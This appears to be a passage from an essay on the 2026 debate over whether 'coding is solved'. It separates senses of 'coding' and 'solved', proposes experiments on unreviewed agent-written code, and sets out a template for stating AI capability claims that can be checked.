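The claim that "coding is solved" is a good test of the method because people repeated it throughout 2026 and meant different things by it. Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, made it on Lenny's Podcast in February. On the episode's page, *Head of Claude Code*, Lenny's Newsletter promised an explanation of why he believed that coding was "solved". According to a transcript on Versolexis, he said it was "largely solved—at least for the kind of programming that I do". Moments later he called coding "pretty much solved", without the limit. He also predicted that over the next few months it would become "increasingly solved for every kind of codebase and tech stack".

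In a later interview, Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, Cherny complained that people take the claim out of context. He said he works on fairly new and simple codebases, while customers such as NASA have big, complicated ones in which the model still makes mistakes. This makes his February prediction hard to judge, because coding wasn't solved for every codebase by then, but "increasingly solved" would be true after any improvement.

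By August, the claim had become stronger again. Huxiu's *Claude Code创始人Boris Cherny：Opus 5可连续运行数周，编程正在被解决* (2026), a Chinese account of another of Cherny's talks, reports him as saying that coding is close to solved for most development tasks. In late November, Rachitsky (2026) titled a podcast episode with Simon Willison *Coding is solved—now what do we do?*, which goes further than what Willison said. In the answer Willison quotes on his blog (*Lenny's Podcast*, 2026), the only engineering skill he describes as fading is the ability to sit down and type out code.

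Two programmers answered the slogan "coding is solved" at length. Mastykarz (2026), in *"Coding is solved" misses the point*, largely accepts it for turning a clear specification into working software, but not for software engineering as a whole. Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, rejects it outright and says the people who make it don't understand software.

### What they agree on

Without the words "coding" and "solved", the three agree on more than their titles suggest:

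| Statement | Who accepts it |
|---|---|
| An agent can write every line of some useful programs | Cherny, Ewerlöf, Mastykarz |
| People should still check code that many others depend on | Cherny, Ewerlöf |
| Agents have more trouble with large, established codebases than with small, new ones | Cherny, Mastykarz |
| Engineers do important work besides writing code | Cherny, Ewerlöf, Mastykarz |

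The second row is the most surprising. Cherny hadn't edited a line by hand since November 2025, but in February he still wanted a person to look at the code, except for prototypes that nobody will run. Ewerlöf lists four kinds of software whose code people can safely leave unread: prototypes, personal tools, throwaway scripts whose results are easy to check, and AI that someone deliberately uses as a weapon. He wants much more care in fields such as healthcare, finance and aviation, where a mistake can lose money or kill people.

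### What they mean by "coding" and "solved"

Cherny uses "coding" for only part of an engineer's job. He told Platformer that typing code used to take up perhaps half of his day, and that the rest went to talking to users, planning, debugging and working out how things behave. Mastykarz makes a similar distinction by dividing the work into four layers: deciding what problem to solve, how users should experience the solution, how the system should provide it, and how to express that in code. He thinks models are becoming exceptionally good at the last. In a mature company, a request to add a button raises questions that are mostly not about code, such as which service owns the feature, why nobody has built it before, and which other systems it will affect.

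Ewerlöf includes much more in "coding". He accepts that creating code has become far cheaper, but counts maintenance, reliability, security and the ability to serve many users as parts of the problem, and says they account for most of the cost.

"Solved" also has at least two senses. A task is solved₁ if agents do nearly all of it and people check the result, and solved₂ if nobody needs to check. Coding₁ is writing code to meet a clear request, and coding₂ is producing software that people can depend on for years. Cherny claimed in February that coding₁ was solved₁ for projects like his. Ewerlöf's main claim is that coding₂ isn't solved₂. Both claims can be true, and to that extent their dispute is about words.

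But Ewerlöf also says that, in his experience, agents don't yet reliably get the code's intended behavior right. This is a factual claim about coding₁, and it conflicts with Mastykarz's view that AI is close to solving it. So the two critics of the slogan seem to disagree more about coding₁ than Mastykarz and Cherny do.

### Whether coding was ever the hard part

Many people respond to AI's success by saying that writing code was never the hard part of the job. Rašić (2026) objects in *"Code was never the hard part" is an insult to all programmers*. If coding was easy, he asks, why did companies pay programmers so much and put them through such difficult interviews? And if deciding what to build was harder, why didn't product managers earn more than developers?

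High pay is reasonable evidence that good programmers were scarce. It is weaker evidence about why software projects fail, which is what some people mean when they say the hard part was something other than writing code. Without the word "hard", the two claims are that few people could write good code and that projects often failed because nobody had understood the customer. Both could easily be true. Rašić thinks that understanding users is critical and that programmers should aim both to understand them and to write good code. Mastykarz also says that writing code was for decades one of the most expensive parts of software development.

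How hard coding is for people doesn't settle whether AI has mastered it. Multiplying two twelve-digit numbers, for example, is hard for people but trivial for a calculator.

### A year without human review

The substantive part of the dispute is what would happen if people stopped reading the code. In February Cherny still thought that people had to check the code, so he and Ewerlöf should both have expected more defects if companies had stopped checking it then.

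Cherny and Ewerlöf disagree about the future. Munis (2026) reports in *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’* that Cherny said engineers still had to understand the underlying principles, but that "in a year or two, it's not going to matter". Ewerlöf thinks that AI will inevitably fail sometimes, and that people can't repair a system they don't understand.

An experiment in early 2028 could test this. Suppose a company uses the same agent to maintain 60 similar services that receive similar requests. Engineers review every change in 30 services picked at random, and only agents review changes in the other 30. After a year, outside engineers who don't know which group a service belongs to count the serious defects and security holes. They also measure how long people take to understand each service and make one new change, because a patch can work perfectly while making later changes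 harder, as happened with Naur's compiler.

If the reviewed services had 45 serious defects and the others had 50, chance could easily explain the difference. If the others had 120, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Cherny's forecast fits the first result better, and Ewerlöf's view fits the second, at least for software where mistakes are expensive. A company could start collecting this data now, since many organizations already let agents review code that agents wrote.

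Cherny has some evidence that agents do maintenance work. Huxiu reports that every day Anthropic runs 20 to 30 automated routines that remove dead code, add tests and merge duplicated parts. The report doesn't show how well agents do this work or how much of it people still have to do.

Ewerlöf makes another testable claim, that the people who don't read AI's code are the most confident in it. Researchers could ask developers to estimate how many defects their AI-written code contains, have someone audit the code, and see whether the estimates were less accurate from developers who hadn't read it.

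Ewerlöf argues that a person always has to be accountable for what AI does, because AI can't be fined or imprisoned. Someone could accept this and still think that an agent writes better code than any engineer. The argument is about what people should demand of those who run software, so neither a count of defects nor a large improvement in agents would affect it.

### Replacing "reasoning" with "inference"

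Højer's proposal to say "inference" instead of "reasoning" changes no prediction about a model. A researcher who replaces "the model reasons about dates" with "the model performs inference about dates" should still expect the same answer to every question about a date, and the same number of errors when someone reorders the facts in a prompt.

The choice of word might change what readers predict. A statistician who sees "inference" may expect the model to do worse on cases unlike its training data, while someone who sees "reasoning" may expect it to apply a rule to any case. Which reader is right depends on the model, so a researcher would do better to report its accuracy on unfamiliar cases than to rely on either word.

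The method of elimination would bar "inference" along with "reasoning", since the two words are close in meaning. Højer and an opponent could then, for example, each predict how often next year's models will break a rule of logic when someone rewords a problem. If Højer predicts 5% and the opponent predicts 0.1%, their dispute is substantive, and testing the models on a few thousand reworded problems could settle it. If they predict the same figure, they disagree only about whether to call logic that a model has learned from data "reasoning".

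### Proving one claim and using another

A common mistake in arguments about AI is to prove a claim in one sense of a word and then use it in another, which philosophers call equivocation. For example, the executive's argument for dismissing programmers is close to "AI writes most code, so companies don't need programmers". Adding subscripts makes the change in meaning obvious: "AI does most of programming₁, so companies don't need people for programming₂".

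Munis's article has a similar gap between its headline and its text. The headline says that software engineers "could go extinct this year". In the article, Cherny says that the *title* of software engineer will start to disappear and that people will use "builder" instead. He later told Platformer that there will be 100 times more engineers than today, if the word covers everyone who writes code or uses agents to write it. The United States has 1.9 million software developers and testers, and 100 times that is 190 million, more than the country's entire labor force, so "engineer" in this forecast can't mean a person with an engineering job. His forecasts can support a headline about extinction or one about growth, depending on what "engineer" means.

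Skeptics make the same kind of mistake when they argue that AI doesn't truly reason and will therefore fail at hard problems. If "truly reason" means applying rules exactly at every step, current models may well not do it, but the conclusion follows only if hard problems require it. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are strong evidence that hard problems don't. If "truly reason" means being able to solve hard problems, the conclusion follows, but the argument assumes what it was supposed to prove.

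A model that proves a famous conjecture has shown that it can find valid steps toward a stated goal. Noticing that a goal is incomplete is a different ability, and the agent in the date job failed at it. Enthusiasts can make the opposite error by concluding from the proof that the model can reason, and therefore that it will notice when an employee's request is ambiguous.

Chalmers warns philosophers against a related mistake, drawing a conclusion about the world directly from how people use a word. He asks them to state the claim that links the two and, ideally, to put the conclusion in other words. This is good advice for arguments about AI too. If a word needs different subscripts in the premise and the conclusion, the missing link between them is usually the claim that most needs evidence.

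### Changing the definition after the result

People can also protect a conclusion by changing a definition once they know the result. In *Machines Who Think*, a 1979 history of AI, Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever someone got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics said that it wasn't thinking, a habit known as the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler turned this observation into a rule that defines intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. Under that rule, no machine could ever count as intelligent, so nothing a machine did could refute the claim that machines aren't intelligent.

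This is partly what happened with "automatic programming", a term people stopped using for compilers once compilers were ordinary. Rašić suspects something similar of programmers who now say that coding was never the hard part, and calls it "cope". The charge is fair against anyone who valued coding skill until AI acquired it, but not against Naur or Joseph Weizenbaum. Decades before any AI could write a useful program, they argued that programming was mostly about understanding.

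The usual reply to complaints about the AI effect is that the early definitions were poor. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it was far from generally intelligent. People who are very good at chess usually have many other abilities, so chess seemed a reasonable test until a machine acquired that skill alone. It was right to drop the test in response to this new evidence, even though doing so looked like changing the standard because a machine had met it.

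To tell an honest revision of a definition from an evasive one, people can apply the new definition to cases other than the one that prompted it. Someone might say, after the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, that real reasoning means choosing which problem to work on. Under that definition, a student who solves a difficult exam question isn't reasoning. If the person won't accept this, they have made a special rule for machines. They should also be able to name something a machine could do to satisfy the new definition, and keep that definition if a machine then does it.

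Supporters of AI sometimes revise their definitions too. Amodei later judged his 90% forecast only by the code at certain companies. If a forecaster writes down before the deadline whose code counts and how to measure it, both sides can judge the forecast the same way.

### Writing a claim that someone can check

In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose roughly that a model can do a task when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The reliability condition rules out lucky guesses, and the condition about trying separates inability from other reasons for failing. For instance, Claude's refusals to answer scrambled competition problems weren't failed attempts.

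The word "tried" is also a problem because a model may not have intentions, so evaluators have to decide what counts as an attempt. If they decide after the test, a supporter can explain away any failure by saying that the model wasn't really trying or that the prompt was bad. Evaluators should therefore state beforehand which instructions and help the model will get.

A claim that people can check has six parts. The table applies them to an invented version of "coding is solved".

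| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code |
| Task | Fixing faults and adding small features in 40 payroll systems that are at least five years old |
| Conditions and help | The agent has the code and tests, may question one employee, and can spend $50 on each request; no person reads the code |
| Success criterion | The employee accepts the change, and nobody traces a serious defect to it within a year |
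| Reliability | At least 95% of requests |
| Comparison | No worse than the systems' own engineers on similar requests, with colleagues reviewing their code |

The rewritten claim is that Claude Opus 5 can complete at least 95% of requests for small changes to 40 old payroll systems without anyone reading its code, and that it does no worse than the systems' own engineers. It runs in Claude Code with a budget of $50 per request and an employee to answer its questions, and a request counts as completed only if nobody traces a serious defect to the change within a year. Nobody has tested this claim, but Cherny, Ewerlöf and Mastykarz could each say how likely they think it is without agreeing on what "coding" means.

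The parts about help and success would both have mattered in the date job. An agent that is allowed to ask an employee questions can find out how the customers write their dates. If the agent doesn't ask, the employee might accept the function on the first day, but someone would probably notice the misread dates within the year, and the change would then count as a failure.

The number of requests matters too. Suppose the agent succeeds at 372 of 400, or 93%. If the results are independent, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, so the true rate could be slightly above 95% and the test wouldn't settle the claim. In practice the margin would be wider, because an agent that misunderstands one payroll system may fail at many of the requests for it. Testing more systems would therefore help more than sending more requests to the same 40.

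Even a clear result would apply only to small changes in old payroll systems. A hospital that wanted to use its own code without reading it would need a separate test, with a stricter definition of a serious defect and probably a required success rate well above 95%.
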